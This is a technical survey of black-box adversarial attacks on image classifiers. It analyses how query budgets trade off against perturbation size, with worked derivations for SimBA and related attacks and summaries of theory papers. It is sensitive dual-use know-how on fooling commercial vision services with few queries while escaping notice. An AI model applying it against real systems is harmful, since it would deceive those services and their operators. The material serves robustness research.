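# Query budget against perturbation size in black-box attacks on image classifiers

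## What a black-box attack spends and what it leaves in the image

An image classifier takes the pixel values of a picture and assigns the picture to one of a fixed list of classes, such as "tabby cat" or "school bus". Most classifiers compute a score for every class and choose the class with the highest score as the label. Researchers have known since 2013 that small, deliberate changes to a picture can make a classifier give the wrong label. The altered picture is called an adversarial example. The difference between it and the original is the perturbation, δ, so an image x becomes x + δ. On ImageNet, a large collection of photographs that researchers commonly use to test classifiers, the early adversarial examples were so close to their originals that people could not see the difference, according to *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014).

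In a white-box attack, the attacker has a copy of the classifier and can compute directly how each pixel should change. In a black-box attack, the attacker can only send images to the classifier and read its answers, as any customer of an online image-recognition service can. Each image sent, together with the answer received, counts as one query. Some attackers also have a similar classifier, called a surrogate model, which they use to guess which changes will work on the target. A black-box attacker tries to limit both the number of queries and the perturbation, which is the change made to the image. Larger changes at each attempt tend to produce a wrong label in fewer queries, but they usually leave a larger perturbation.

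An untargeted attack succeeds if the classifier assigns any wrong label, while a targeted attack needs the label that the attacker chose beforehand. Targeted attacks are harder because every targeted success would also count as an untargeted one.

### Scores and labels

A score-based attack sees the classifier's confidence scores, while a decision-based attack sees only the predicted label. Akhtar, Mian and colleagues (2021) class both as query-based attacks in *Advances in adversarial attacks and defenses in computer vision*. Brendel, Rauber and Bethge (2017) argued in *Decision-Based Adversarial Attacks* for studying the decision-based kind because deployed systems rarely reveal scores. However, Guo, Gardner and colleagues (2019) pointed out in *Simple Black-box Adversarial Attacks* that the commercial services Clarifai and Google Cloud Vision do return them. Some services return scores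 for only the top few classes.

Attackers need far fewer queries when they can see the classifier's scores. In *Black-box Adversarial Attacks with Limited Queries and Information*, Ilyas, Engstrom and colleagues (2018) ran targeted attacks on one ImageNet classifier, keeping the perturbation limit fixed and varying what the attacker could see. The median attack took 11,550 queries with all the scores, 49,624 with only the top class and its score, and about 2.7 million with only the top label. The success rate also fell, from 99.2% to 93.6% to 90%. The label-only attack was tested on 100 images and the others on 1,000, and each attack used a different algorithm, so the ratios are rough. But the label-only attack took more than 200 times as many queries as the attack with all the scores, so that ratio could be well off and still be large.

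### Measuring the change

Norms are the usual measures of a perturbation's size. If an attacker changes the pixel brightnesses of a three-pixel grey image from (0.50, 0.20, 0.80) to (0.53, 0.16, 0.80), where 0 is black and 1 is white, the perturbation is δ = (0.03, −0.04, 0).

- The L2 norm is its Euclidean length: √(0.03² + 0.04² + 0²) = 0.05.
- The L∞ norm is the largest change to any single value: 0.04.

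If the attacker had instead moved all three pixels by 0.04, the L∞ norm would still be 0.04, but the L2 norm would rise to about 0.069, because L2 adds up changes across the picture while L∞ measures only the largest change. A colour picture of 299 by 299 pixels holds 268,203 values, so changing each by 0.05 gives an L∞ norm of 0.05 and an L2 norm of about 26. Some papers count brightness from 0 to 255, where the same 0.05 becomes roughly 13. Below, ρ is the perturbation norm, which is L2 unless L∞ is named.

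### Two limits and a success rate

Guo and colleagues state the attacker's task as a minimisation under two limits:

minimise ℓ_y(x + δ) over δ, subject to ‖δ‖₂ < norm cap and Q ≤ B.

Here y is the correct class and ℓ_y measures the classifier's confidence in it. The simplest choice for ℓ_y is the probability the classifier assigns to y. A targeted attack instead raises the probability of the attacker's chosen class. Q is the number of queries the attack uses on the image, and the query budget B is the maximum it may use. The norm cap is a limit on ρ.

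Lowering a classifier's confidence in the correct class can cause an error but doesn't guarantee one. A classifier may give the correct class a probability of 0.40 and be wrong because another class has 0.45, or give it 0.20 and be right because the remaining 0.80 is spread over hundreds of classes. *Square Attack* (Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues, 2019) avoids this problem by minimising a margin, the score of the correct class minus the highest score among the others. The label is wrong once the margin falls below zero.

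For some images, the attack finds no perturbation within both the stated query budget and the norm cap. The success rate is the share of attacked images that the classifier gets wrong within these limits, and Guo and colleagues treat it as a third dimension of evaluation, alongside queries and norm. They warn that an attacker can artificially lower the query count by accepting a lower success rate or a larger perturbation. Giving up early on difficult images saves queries and keeps the average norm low, but more attacks fail. Continuing to attack those images produces more successes at a small norm but takes more queries. These trade-offs apply to a given attack on a given classifier. A better attack can improve all three figures at once, but a comparison that reports only two of them is of little use because the third may have worsened.

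The reported query count depends on the counting convention. *GRAPE* (2026) stops counting at the first misclassified image and counts a failed attack at the full budget. Other papers average over successful attacks only. Suppose an attack with a budget of 10,000 queries succeeds on 90 out of 100 images, after 500 queries each. Its average is 500 queries if failures are excluded and 1,450 if they are included. The choice of images can also make an attack look better. Guo and colleagues started only with images that the classifier labelled correctly, since an image it already got wrong would count as a success before the attack began.

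### Growing, capping or shrinking the perturbation

Attacks differ in when they deal with the norm, and "step size" changes its meaning accordingly.

The simplest approach is to start from the original image and let the perturbation grow, as Guo and colleagues' attack, SimBA, does. The attacker tries a small change of fixed length ε, the step size, and keeps it only if the classifier's confidence in the correct class falls. T is the number of changes the attack keeps. SimBA doesn't check the perturbation's norm, ρ, as it runs, so the attacker controls ρ only indirectly, through ε and the number of steps, and learns its final value when the label changes.

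A norm-capped attack sets a limit on the perturbation size, searches within it, and stops at the first misclassification. In the score-based attack of Ilyas and colleagues, the attacker uses a batch of queries to estimate which way to move each pixel value, moves every value by a fixed amount called the step size, and then clips any change that exceeds the cap. Each step uses one batch, so a budget of 10,000 queries allows 200 steps with batches of 50.

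Andriushchenko and colleagues start the L∞ version of their attack with vertical stripes that differ from the original image by the full cap. Each later trial repaints one square patch, again at full strength, and the patches shrink as the search goes on. With 10,000 iterations available, the patch's share of the image halves eight times, first at iteration 10 and last at iteration 8,000. They compare this with reducing the step size in ordinary optimisation. A larger patch is a larger step, but the finished perturbation has practically the same L∞ norm whatever the patch sizes. Step size therefore mostly affects how many queries the search needs when the perturbation is capped, but it also affects the norm when the perturbation can grow freely.

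A norm-minimising attack starts with an image that the classifier already gets wrong and uses its queries to shrink the perturbation. The Boundary Attack of Brendel and colleagues starts from random noise or, in a targeted attack, from a picture of the target class. It then moves along the border between right and wrong labels, taking small steps sideways and towards the original image, and rejects any step that brings the correct label back. This suits an attacker who sees only labels, because every query at the border is informative, whereas small changes far from it never alter the label. The size of each step is a fraction of the remaining distance to the original, so an inward step of 1% covers 0.5 when the distance is 50 and 0.05 when it is 5.

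The Boundary Attack starts from an image that is already misclassified, so its success rate is 100% from the start and is informative only under a norm cap. A single run gives a norm for every image, and from these norms we can calculate the success rate at any cap. *Adversarial Frontiers* (2026) bases its evaluation on curves of success rate against norm cap, with sets of attacks for three query budgets. However, Andriushchenko and colleagues left most attacks that seek a minimal norm out of their comparison because such attacks need significantly more queries than norm-capped ones. The two approaches can also overlap, as when Ilyas and colleagues, with access to only the top score, started from an image of the target class and tightened the permitted region until it met a preset cap.

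ε is the step size in some of these papers and the norm cap in others, so "a larger ε" may mean a larger trial change or a looser limit on the perturbation.

| Attack | Perturbation norm during the attack | Step size in the original notation | Norm cap in the original notation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guo and colleagues | grows from zero | ε | ρ |
| Ilyas and colleagues, all scores visible | stays within the cap | η | ε |
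| Andriushchenko and colleagues | at or near the cap throughout | none; the side of the square, h, plays the part | ε |
| Brendel and colleagues | shrinks from a large value | ε inward, δ overall, both relative to the distance left | none |

Notation still varies in newer work. *Mitigating Black-Box Score-Based Query Attacks via Gradient Confusion* (2026) uses μ for the step size and Q for the query budget, not the number of queries made. Below, ε always means step size, whatever letter a paper uses.

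### Why queries are scarce

An attack that needs few queries is more dangerous, most obviously because queries cost money. In 2018, Ilyas and colleagues put the cost of a million-query attack on one commercial service at about $2,400. They also note that a slow classifier limits how many images an attacker can try, and that services impose rate limits. A service may even lock when someone queries it too often, according to *A Review of Adversarial Attacks in Computer Vision* (2023). A defender who looks for unusual patterns, such as thousands of nearly identical images from one account, may also catch the attack before it succeeds.

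A plain query count gives every query the same weight, but some queries may be riskier for the attacker than others. For example, an image that trips a content filter may draw attention, while one that passes does not. In *Rewriting the Budget*, Salmani, Abdollahpoorrostam and Moosavi-Dezfooli (2025) therefore weight queries by type and minimise the weighted total. They report lower weighted totals and smaller perturbations than existing decision-based attacks, with improvements of up to 40% in some settings. Most experiments still use the plain count.

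### Why a small norm is only a proxy

Attackers limit the norm of the perturbation so that people won't notice the change. *Reinforcement Learning Inspired Black-box Adversarial Attacks for Computer Vision* (2026), like most of the field, uses a bound on the norm as a proxy for this condition. It is a poor proxy, because people can notice some changes with a small norm and miss some with a large one.

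A change can have a large norm and still be hard to see. In *On the Suitability of Lp-norms for Creating and Preventing Adversarial Examples*, Sharif, Bauer and Reiter (2018) give the example of two small pictures, a dog and a horse, that are slightly shifted and rotated. The pictures look much the same afterwards, but the L∞ norm of the difference is at least 0.87 out of a possible 1. *Is current research on adversarial robustness addressing the right problem?* (2022) includes the same example and also the reverse case, where removing a few important edges is obvious to a viewer but produces a difference with a very small norm.

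Sharif and colleagues showed people two sets of altered thumbnails, both at an L2 distance of 6 from the originals. One set was built to resemble the originals and the other was built not to. Participants named the object correctly 93% of the time on unaltered images, 89% on the first set and 57% on the second. At an L∞ distance of 0.1, the figures were 91%, 79% and 36%. The results show that limiting the norm alone does not rule out changes that confuse people. The researchers acknowledge that the results do not show that ordinary attacks produce such changes, since the second set was designed to confuse people.

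An attacker who hopes to escape attention needs people to see no change at all, which is a stricter test than whether they can still recognise the object. *Should Adversarial Attacks Use Pixel p-Norm?* (Sen, Zhu and colleagues, 2019) measured how strong a perturbation must be before people notice it. Participants strengthened a perturbation step by step until they could just see it; 42 of 68 passed the attention checks. On a photograph of a cat, the perturbation changed 288 red values, all by the same amount. The median participant noticed it at a change of 62 levels out of 255 when the altered pixels were scattered over the picture, and at 37 when they were around the eyes. Every p-norm, including L2 and L∞, assigns these two perturbations the same size at equal strength, so none can explain the difference. The study used only three photographs, and participants had seen the original first,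 which an inspector in practice may not have.

Better measures may exist. Fezza, Bakhti and colleagues (2019), in *Perceptual Evaluation of Adversarial Attacks for CNN-based Image Classification*, also found that these norms do not track human judgement, and tested fifteen possible replacements. In *Perceptual Adversarial Robustness* (2020), a distance called LPIPS, which compares a neural network's responses to the two images, correlated with what people noticed at r = 0.94. Sen and colleagues had found that a simpler distance of that type, taken from the last hidden layer of another network, matched human judgement poorly, so the details of the measure seem to matter. Norms persist largely because they are easy to compute and other papers report them. They are probably adequate for ranking two results of the same attack on the same picture, but much less so for comparing an attack that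 adds faint noise with one that adds coloured squares.

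## Why larger steps save queries and enlarge the perturbation

SimBA, which does not limit the size of the perturbation, is a good attack for studying step size because the attacker chooses only the step size ε and the set of directions to step in.

### How SimBA works

The directions form an orthonormal basis. Each has length 1, each is at right angles to all the others, and together they can build any image of the same size. The simplest choice is the pixel basis, in which each direction changes one colour value of one pixel. A picture of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 colour values and therefore 150,528 directions. The attack runs as follows:

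1. Send the original image and record the probability that the classifier gives to the correct class.
2. Pick at random a direction q that the attack has not used before.
3. Add a step of length ε along q to the current image and send the result. If the probability of the correct class has fallen, keep the change.
4. If it has not fallen, subtract the step instead and send that image. Keep this change if the probability has fallen, and otherwise drop the direction.
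5. Stop if the label is wrong. If it is still right, return to step 2.

Guo and colleagues reason that images usually lie close to the border between two classes, so the attacker doesn't have to choose the direction carefully.

With the same three-pixel grey image (0.50, 0.20, 0.80), ε = 0.1 and a starting probability of 0.90, the attacker might draw the second pixel first. Raising it to 0.30 increases the probability to 0.91, so the attacker tries 0.10, gets 0.87 and keeps the change. Raising the third pixel to 0.90 then gives 0.83, and the attacker keeps that change without testing the other sign. The two accepted steps took three queries, and the perturbation is now δ = (0, −0.1, 0.1), with a norm of about 0.141.

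Guo and colleagues report an average of 1.4 to 1.5 queries per update. We would expect 1.5 if exactly one sign worked in each direction, and either sign were equally likely to work, because half the directions would take one query and half two.

The norm follows from Pythagoras. After T accepted steps the perturbation is a sum, δ = α₁q₁ + … + α_Tq_T, where each α is either ε or −ε. The directions are at right angles, so every product of two different directions is zero and only the squares remain:

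ρ² = α₁² + … + α_T² = Tε², and so ρ = √T·ε.

Guo and colleagues write ρ ≤ √T·ε because their T includes the directions that the attack drops, which add nothing to the norm. When T counts only accepted steps, ρ equals √T·ε unless something shortens a step. *Revisiting Adversarial Perception Attacks and Defense Methods on Autonomous Driving Systems* (2025) still relies on the bound, restating it in squared form for attacks on driving software.

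Drawing each direction only once keeps the L2 norm low. A hundred steps of 0.2 in orthogonal directions give a norm of 2, while a hundred such steps in the same direction would give 20. In the pixel basis, drawing each direction only once also keeps every colour value from changing by more than the step size ε, so the L∞ norm equals ε.

### Steps the norm allows and steps the attack needs

Guo and colleagues conclude that an attacker with few queries can raise ε to finish in fewer iterations, but the perturbation will have a larger L2 norm. If a small norm matters more, the attacker can lower ε, which allows quadratically more queries at the same norm.

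Under a norm cap, the bound permits cap²/ε² accepted steps. With a cap of 4, that is 400 steps at ε = 0.2 and 1,600 at ε = 0.1. But the bound does not determine how many steps the attack needs before the label changes. If the attack needed T steps at ε and 4T steps at ε/2, small steps would be pointless, because the final norm would still be √(4T)·(ε/2) = √T·ε.

To find the number needed, we have to assume something about the classifier. Guo and colleagues leave a fuller analysis to later work, and the model below is worked out here rather than taken from a paper. Let m be the correct class's margin over the runner-up at the start. Let a be the mean gain, the amount by which an accepted step of length 1 would lower the margin. The model is locally linear: it assumes that a stays the same throughout the attack and that a step of length ε lowers the margin by aε. Then

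- T = m/(aε), because the steps together have to remove the whole margin;
- Q ≈ 1.5T = 1.5m/(aε);
- ρ² = Tε² = mε/a.

Multiplying the last two gives Qρ² ≈ 1.5(m/a)², which doesn't depend on ε. Halving the step size doubles the queries and divides the norm by √2, so an attacker who wants half the norm must cut the step size to a quarter and use four times as many queries.

With m = 2 and a = 0.05, the figures are:

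| Step size ε | Accepted steps T | Queries Q | Norm ρ | Total change Tε |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 400 | 600 | 2.00 | 40 |
| 0.2 | 200 | 300 | 2.83 | 40 |
| 0.4 | 100 | 150 | 4.00 | 40 |

The attack has to make the same total change, m/a = 40, at every step size (last column), and this explains the other columns. Smaller steps spread that change over more directions, which reduces its Euclidean length. The tradeoff is better for the L∞ norm, which equals ε in the pixel basis, so halving it only doubles the queries.

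Under this model, some combinations of limits also leave no workable step size. If the norm cap is 2 and the query budget is 300, the cap rules out any ε above 0.1 and the budget rules out any ε below 0.2, so the attack fails. For this image, the budget times the square of the cap must be at least 2,400 for any step size to work, and here it is 1,200. Guo and colleagues suggest choosing ε adaptively to make the best use of both limits, but leave that to future work.

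A theorem about smooth functions gives a similar count. Alfarra, Pérez and colleagues (2021), in *Combating Adversaries with Anti-Adversaries*, analysed a slightly altered SimBA that always tests both signs and may draw a direction more than once. They showed that this version is equivalent to an existing optimisation method. That method, from *Stochastic Three Points Method for Unconstrained Smooth Minimization* (2019), compares the current point with one step forwards and one step back along a random direction, and moves to the best of the three. For the pixel basis, Alfarra and colleagues give a sufficient number of iterations, each costing two queries:

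G / ((g/d − Lε/2)·ε).

G is the most the attacker's loss could still rise, d is the number of colour values and L is a limit on how quickly the slopes of the loss can change. The analysis runs until the absolute values of the slopes add up to less than g. So g/d is an average absolute slope per colour value and corresponds to a, while G corresponds to m. If the loss is linear, L is zero and the formula reduces to m/(aε).

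The curvature term Lε/2 reduces the benefit of larger steps. The theorem covers only step sizes below g/(dL). Within that range a larger step always lowers the query count, but at the upper end the count is twice what the straight-line formula gives. Alfarra and colleagues call this count a minimum query budget, although the theorem shows only that it is enough. The theorem also guarantees only that the expected slopes become small at some point, where the classifier may still label the image correctly.

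### Where the model fails

The number of directions in the basis limits how small the steps can be in a single pass. In the example above, spreading a total change of 40 over all 150,528 directions requires steps of about 0.00027, gives a norm of about 0.10 and takes roughly 226,000 queries. With smaller steps, the attack would use up every direction before the label changed. The attacker could start a second pass, but two equal steps along the same direction add 4ε² to ρ² instead of 2ε², so the bound √T·ε no longer holds. Occasional repeats matter less. If each attack draws 400 directions at random from the 150,528, we would expect about one repeat every two attacks.

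Colour values must stay between 0 and 1, so the attacker clips any step that would leave this range. A value of 0.95 can rise by only 0.05, however large ε is. If values were spread evenly across the range, clipping would shorten 10% of steps at ε = 0.1 and 40% at ε = 0.4. A shortened step adds less to the norm but also tends to lower the margin less.

A real classifier's response is only approximately linear. Guo and colleagues took single steps from the original image along random directions and plotted the fall in the correct class's probability against the step size ε. On ResNet-50, a standard ImageNet classifier, the average fall was almost linear in ε, which supports the linear model. However, some directions helped at small ε and hurt at large ε, and only 73% of pixel directions lowered the probability with either sign. The plot covers only single steps, so it doesn't show whether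 later steps in an attack gain as much as the first.

*Learning Black-Box Attackers with Transferable Priors and Query Feedback* (2020) suggests that later steps can be a problem. The paper improves SimBA's choice of pixels, but the improved attack still wastes queries and sometimes fails, possibly because of a cold start and local minima. At a local minimum, the classifier still labels the image correctly, but no available step lowers the score. Alternating the search with an attack based on a surrogate model raised the success rate and saved queries. In the linear model an attack cannot get stuck this way, because a step along any direction lowers the score if it has the right sign.

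### Checking the model against SimBA's averages

On ImageNet, SimBA's untargeted attacks with step size ε = 0.2 produced perturbations with an average norm ρ of 3.98. The formula T = ρ²/ε² then gives about 396 accepted steps, which should take about 594 queries at 1.5 queries per step. The reported average is 1,665 queries.

Rejected directions explain part of the gap. If 27% of directions fail with both signs, each of them uses two queries without producing a step, and the average number of queries per accepted step rises from 1.5 to about 2.24. That brings the estimate to 887 queries. However, the average per direction tried would then be 1.64, which is hard to reconcile with the reported 1.4 to 1.5 per update.

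Averaging explains another part of the gap, because the norm grows with the square root of the number of steps. If one image needs 100 steps and another 900, their norms are 2 and 6. The average norm of 4 implies 400 steps, but the true average is 500. SimBA's query counts are very uneven, with a median of 944 and a mean of 1,665. If they follow a lognormal distribution, which is common for such skewed data, correcting for this effect raises the estimate by about a third, to roughly 1,180.

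Clipping also causes steps to be undercounted, because a shortened step adds less than ε² to ρ². If colour values were evenly spread, correcting for this would raise the estimate by about 15%, to around 1,360. These corrections are rough, but together they account for most of the difference.

Estimating queries from the average norm works much less well for SimBA-DCT, the version of the attack that steps along smooth wave patterns instead of single pixels. Its average norm of 3.06 implies 234 accepted steps. Rejections should be rare, since 98% of its directions lowered the probability in the single-step test. Allowing for them and for the skew gives about 540 queries, but the reported average is 1,283. The most likely explanation is that directions fail more often as an attack goes on, especially on difficult images, and a test from the original image would miss this.

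SimBA's results on CIFAR-10, a set of 32-by-32-pixel images, support the same conclusion. The average norm was 2.04, which implies 104 accepted steps if the step size was again 0.2. The attack used 322 queries on average, or 3.1 per accepted step. The median was 297 queries, so skew can explain little of this ratio. A rejection rate of about 44% would be enough to produce it without any clipping.

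The figure of 1.5 queries per accepted step is too low, since SimBA used closer to 3 or 4 in pixel space. If this number is the same at every step size, the fourfold rule still holds, because every query count rises by the same factor. If larger steps fail more often, they save fewer queries than the model predicts. Only tests that vary ε can show which is the case.

### Searching in fewer directions

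The product Qρ² depends on m and a. The image and the classifier determine m, so the attacker cannot control it, but a depends on the directions the attacker searches. Unlike a change of step size, better directions reduce both the number of queries and the size of the perturbation. In the worked example, doubling a to 0.1 at ε = 0.2 cuts the queries from 300 to 150 and the norm from 2.83 to 2.00.

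Low-frequency directions are the best-known example. The discrete cosine transform describes a picture as a sum of wave patterns, from broad changes in brightness to fine ripples. These patterns form an orthonormal basis, so the bound √T·ε also holds for them. SimBA-DCT draws only from the lowest frequencies at first and adds higher ones if it runs out. In the single-step test, the probability fell more steeply along low-frequency directions than along pixels, so a is larger.

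Guo, Frank and Weinberger (2018), in *Low Frequency Adversarial Perturbation*, had already found signs of this with random noise. They added noise of fixed norm to 1,000 ImageNet images and counted how often the label changed. It changed most often when the noise was limited to the lowest eighth of frequencies along each side of the image (1/64 of all directions), and least often when the noise was drawn from the full space. Classifiers seem to rely heavily on broad patterns, so a random low-frequency change is more likely to affect their predictions.

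The drawback is that a smaller set of directions runs out sooner. In the linear model, an attack that uses all k of its directions reaches a norm of m/(a√k), which smaller steps cannot reduce. Restricting the search to 1/64 of the directions therefore raises this minimum eightfold, and a would have to rise eightfold to offset the increase. With 2,352 directions and a doubled to 0.1, the minimum in the example is 0.41 instead of 0.10. An attacker with few queries would never get near either minimum, but one with many queries and a strict norm cap might.

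Guo, Frank and Weinberger measured the loss with a white-box attack that looks for small perturbations, so the number of black-box queries played no part:

| Directions available | Success rate | Mean squared error | Norm relative to the full space |
|---|---|---|---|
| 150,528 (all) | 100% | 2.78 × 10⁻⁵ | 1 |
| 2,352 | 100% | 6.94 × 10⁻⁵ | about 1.6 |
| 588 | 95.5% | 1.61 × 10⁻⁴ | about 2.4 |
| 147 | 56% | 1.56 × 10⁻⁴ | about 2.4 |

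The last column is the square root of the ratio of the errors. The bottom row probably looks better than it should, because the attack failed on nearly half the images, and those were presumably the hard ones. Guo, Frank and Weinberger describe the perturbations from 2,352 directions as near-optimal, which is fair if a perturbation with a 60% larger norm is still invisible.

The same limit applies to SimBA. In targeted attacks on ImageNet, the low-frequency version had a lower median query count than the pixel version (4,854 against 7,038). But it failed on about 2.5% of images even after 60,000 queries, while the pixel version succeeded on all of them. On the small CIFAR-10 images, the low-frequency version had no advantage, with an average of 353 queries and a norm of 2.21, against 322 and 2.04 for the pixel version. Guo and colleagues attribute this to the smaller number of dimensions.

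#### What random subspaces cost

An attacker who uses k directions can reach only the images in a k-dimensional subspace. *Robustness of classifiers* (Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard, 2016) analyses how much this increases the perturbation norm when the subspace is random. If the border between classes is flat, the smallest perturbation in the subspace that changes the label is, with high probability, about √(d/k) times as large as the smallest one in the full d-dimensional space. An attacker limited to 1% of the dimensions therefore needs a perturbation about ten times as large.

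A random subspace of 2,352 out of 150,528 dimensions should need eight times the full-space norm, whereas the low-frequency subspace needed only about 1.6 times, so the choice of directions matters as well as their number.

The rule also gives another way to derive the fourfold law. After T accepted steps, SimBA has moved within a subspace of T randomly chosen directions, so the smallest norm it could have reached is about √(d/T) times the full-space minimum. Halving the norm therefore requires four times as many directions and about four times as many queries. SimBA's perturbation is slightly larger than the smallest in its subspace because it takes equal steps in every direction instead of longer ones where the score falls faster. If the slopes follow a normal distribution, its norm is about 25% larger.

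Fawzi and colleagues extend the result to curved borders, but the smaller the subspace, the flatter the border must be. For a subspace with 1% of the dimensions, the border's radius of curvature must be about 500 times the distance from the image to the border. They report that their estimates still fit very closely for the deep networks they tested.

Godfrey, Kvinge and colleagues (2023), in *How many dimensions are required to find an adversarial example?*, tested how attack success depends on k and the norm cap. They used projected gradient descent, a white-box attack that uses the classifier's gradients and pulls the perturbation back whenever it exceeds the cap. For each image, they drew a new random subspace, made either of randomly chosen pixel values or of randomly rotated directions, and let the attack move only within it. They tested a different network on each dataset (ImageNet,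 CIFAR-10 and MNIST).

Success fell sharply only when k dropped below about 10% of d. More importantly, the curves of success against norm cap for different k had nearly the same shape. They fell almost on top of one another when Godfrey and colleagues plotted success against

- norm cap × √(k/d) for the L2 norm;
- norm cap × k/d for the L∞ norm.

An attacker with a quarter of the directions needs twice the L2 cap or four times the L∞ cap to reach the same success rate. In the linear model, likewise, halving the perturbation's L2 norm takes four times as many steps, and halving its L∞ norm takes twice as many.

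Godfrey and colleagues also derive the rule from a linear classifier with two classes. If k of the d weights are chosen at random, their squares add up, on average, to k/d of the sum for all the weights. The slope within the subspace is then √(k/d) of the full slope, so the L2 norm of the perturbation must grow by a factor of √(d/k) to compensate. For L∞, the slope depends on the sum of the weights' absolute values instead of their squares, so the factor is d/k.

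While setting up the experiment, the researchers found that common step sizes were too small for the attack to reach its norm cap, so they used a step of 2 × cap/√T in the L2 case, where T is the number of steps. This is SimBA's bound rearranged to give the step size, with a safety factor of two, although they derived it by treating the attack as a random walk, an assumption they call almost certainly false. The experiments are good evidence for how the norm depends on the number of directions, but weaker evidence about queries, because the attack read the slopes directly instead of using queries to estimate them.

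In *Origins of Low-dimensional Adversarial Perturbations*, Dohmatob, Guo and Goibert (2022) ask what share of images an attacker can fool within a given subspace. They estimate an image's distance from the border by dividing its score by the length of the score's gradient, the list of slopes for all the colour values. They also measure the subspace's alignment, α, the share of the gradient's length that lies within it. For a random k-dimensional subspace of the d-dimensional image space, α is about √(k/d).

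For two-class classifiers with smoothly changing gradients, the share of images on which the attacker can fool the classifier is at least the share whose estimated distance is below α × cap/2, minus allowances for images where the alignment or gradient is too weak. This guarantee holds only for small norm caps, and the largest cap it covers shrinks as the gradients change more quickly. If the score is a convex function and α is the largest alignment at any image, the share fooled is at most the share whose distance is below α × cap. For a random subspace, α × cap equals norm cap × √(k/d), the same quantity as in the ImageNet experiments. Dohmatob and colleagues checked the lower bounds on simulated data and on a network that told handwritten zeros from eights, and the measured shares were always above the bounds.

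A small subspace can still have a large α if it contains the directions in which the gradients of many images point. Dohmatob and colleagues prove this for subspaces built from the main directions of the gradients, which an attacker could estimate from a surrogate model. They also cite SimBA as evidence that few dimensions are enough, but they mistake its 1,665 queries for the number of perturbed coordinates, which was probably a quarter to a third of that.

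### What query-complexity theory proves

The fourfold law describes attacks like SimBA, and a cleverer attack might do better. Ruling that out requires a lower bound on the number of queries any attack needs. Głuch and Urbanke prove several such bounds in *Query Complexity of Adversarial Attacks* (2020), but for a rather different problem.

Their classifiers have two classes and return only labels. The attacker has unlimited computing power and knows the distribution of the data, the true labels and the learning algorithm, but not the training set or any random choices made in training. After at most q queries, the attacker must commit to a rule for moving every possible image by no more than the norm cap. The query complexity is the smallest q that lets some attacker cause at least half the errors possible with full knowledge of the classifier, for at least 99% of training sets. The attacker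 uses one set of queries to learn about the classifier, whereas SimBA starts again with each image.

The main theorem follows from a counting argument. The answers to q yes-or-no queries have at most 2^q possible outcomes, so the attacker can choose among at most 2^q rules. Suppose no single rule works against more than a share s of the classifiers that training might produce. Then 2^q rules cover at most a share 2^q·s, and an attacker who wants to succeed with probability P needs at least log₂(P/s) queries. If s is one in a million and P is 99%, that is 20 queries. This minimum is higher when training could have put the classifier's decision boundaries in many different places.

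Głuch and Urbanke apply the theorem to specific cases:

- **Nearest neighbour.** This classifier gives each point the label of its closest training example. For data on two parallel line segments in a plane, the number of queries grows at least in proportion to the number of training examples. This result uses a stricter definition of success than half the possible errors. A straight-line classifier on the same data would probably need only a constant number, since two searches along the border would locate it.
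- **Concentric spheres.** The data lie on two spheres, one inside the other, in d dimensions. If the classifier's errors form a single randomly placed cap on one sphere, the attacker needs a number of queries proportional to d, again for more than half the possible errors. Głuch and Urbanke conjecture that a real network trained on this task is at least as hard to attack, but do not prove it.
- **Accurate classifiers.** Suppose training produces an error rate e, no point near the data is misclassified with a probability above C·e, and an attacker with full knowledge could fool a share η of images. Then the attack needs at least log(η/(3Ce)) queries. With e at one in a million, C = 1 and η = 1/2, that is 18 queries when the logarithm is to base 2.
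- **A randomised defence.** Adding randomness to any classifier can force the attacker to use a number of queries at least proportional to s/(√d × cap), where s is now the distance between the two classes. The error rate at most doubles.

None of these results bounds the trade-off between queries and norm for an attack like SimBA. They don't include step size, and they don't cover attacks that use scores or have a separate query budget for each image. Only the result for the randomised defence gives an explicit formula for how the required number of queries changes with the norm cap. In that formula, halving the cap doubles the lower bound rather than quadrupling it. Ignoring the unknown constant, the bound for an image with 150,528 colour values exceeds one query only when the cap is below about 1/388 of the distance between the classes.

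## Experiments that change only the step size

According to the linear model, an attack with steps ten times as long needs a tenth of the queries. Guo and colleagues tested this only for single steps, with a plot showing that the correct class's probability falls almost linearly. They concluded that SimBA is not very sensitive to ε, so an attacker can choose ε mainly by how large a norm they can accept.

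"Simple Black-box Adversarial Attacks" fixes the step size ε at 0.2 in its attacks. Its claim that larger steps save queries but enlarge the norm therefore rests on the bound √T·ε, where T is the number of steps, and not on attacks at different step sizes. The paper also plots the average norm against the number of queries, but with a single ε this only shows how the perturbation grows during an attack.

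Comparing results from different papers doesn't isolate the effect of step size. *Learning Black-Box Attackers with Transferable Priors and Query Feedback* includes a SimBA attack on ResNet-50 with a step setting of 0.1, half of Guo and colleagues' value. Halving the step should have doubled the queries, but the attack averaged 874, compared with Guo and colleagues' 1,665. It also spread each change over neighbouring pixels, lowered a margin instead of a probability, and used different images, so we can't tell how the smaller step affected the number of queries.

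### A tenfold larger step

Lord, Mueller and Bertinetto (2022), in *Attacking Deep Networks with Surrogate-Based Adversarial Black-Box Methods Is Easy*, ran the same attack at two step sizes, 0.2 and 2. The attack was SimBA-ODS, which Tashiro, Song and Ermon (2020), in *Diversity Can Be Transferred*, had built by replacing SimBA's fixed directions with output-diversified (ODS) ones. The attacker finds an ODS direction as follows:

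1. Draw a random weight between −1 and 1 for every class.
2. Multiply the surrogate model's class scores by these weights and add them up.
3. Compute the gradient of this sum at the current image, which is the direction that raises it fastest, and scale it to length 1.

The attacker then tests this direction as in SimBA. The three steps above use only the surrogate, so they cost no queries.

Most random changes to an image barely affect a classifier's scores. ODS directions are constructed to change the surrogate's scores, and they usually change the target's too. Tashiro and colleagues found that the target's scores for different altered images were about ten times as far apart with ODS directions as with random noise. ODS also searches a much smaller space. If a surrogate with 1,000 classes is locally linear, all its ODS directions at a given image lie in a subspace of at most 1,000 dimensions,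 whereas the full space for a 299 by 299 colour image has 268,203.

Tashiro and colleagues kept ε at 0.2 and attacked ResNet-50 with four surrogates and 300 images. SimBA-ODS took 242 queries on average and ended with a median norm of 1.40, compared with 909 queries and 2.95 for SimBA-DCT. In targeted attacks, SimBA-ODS took 3,503 queries and ended with a norm of 3.55, compared with 7,114 and 7.00 for SimBA-DCT. Better directions reduced both queries and norm, as the linear model predicts.

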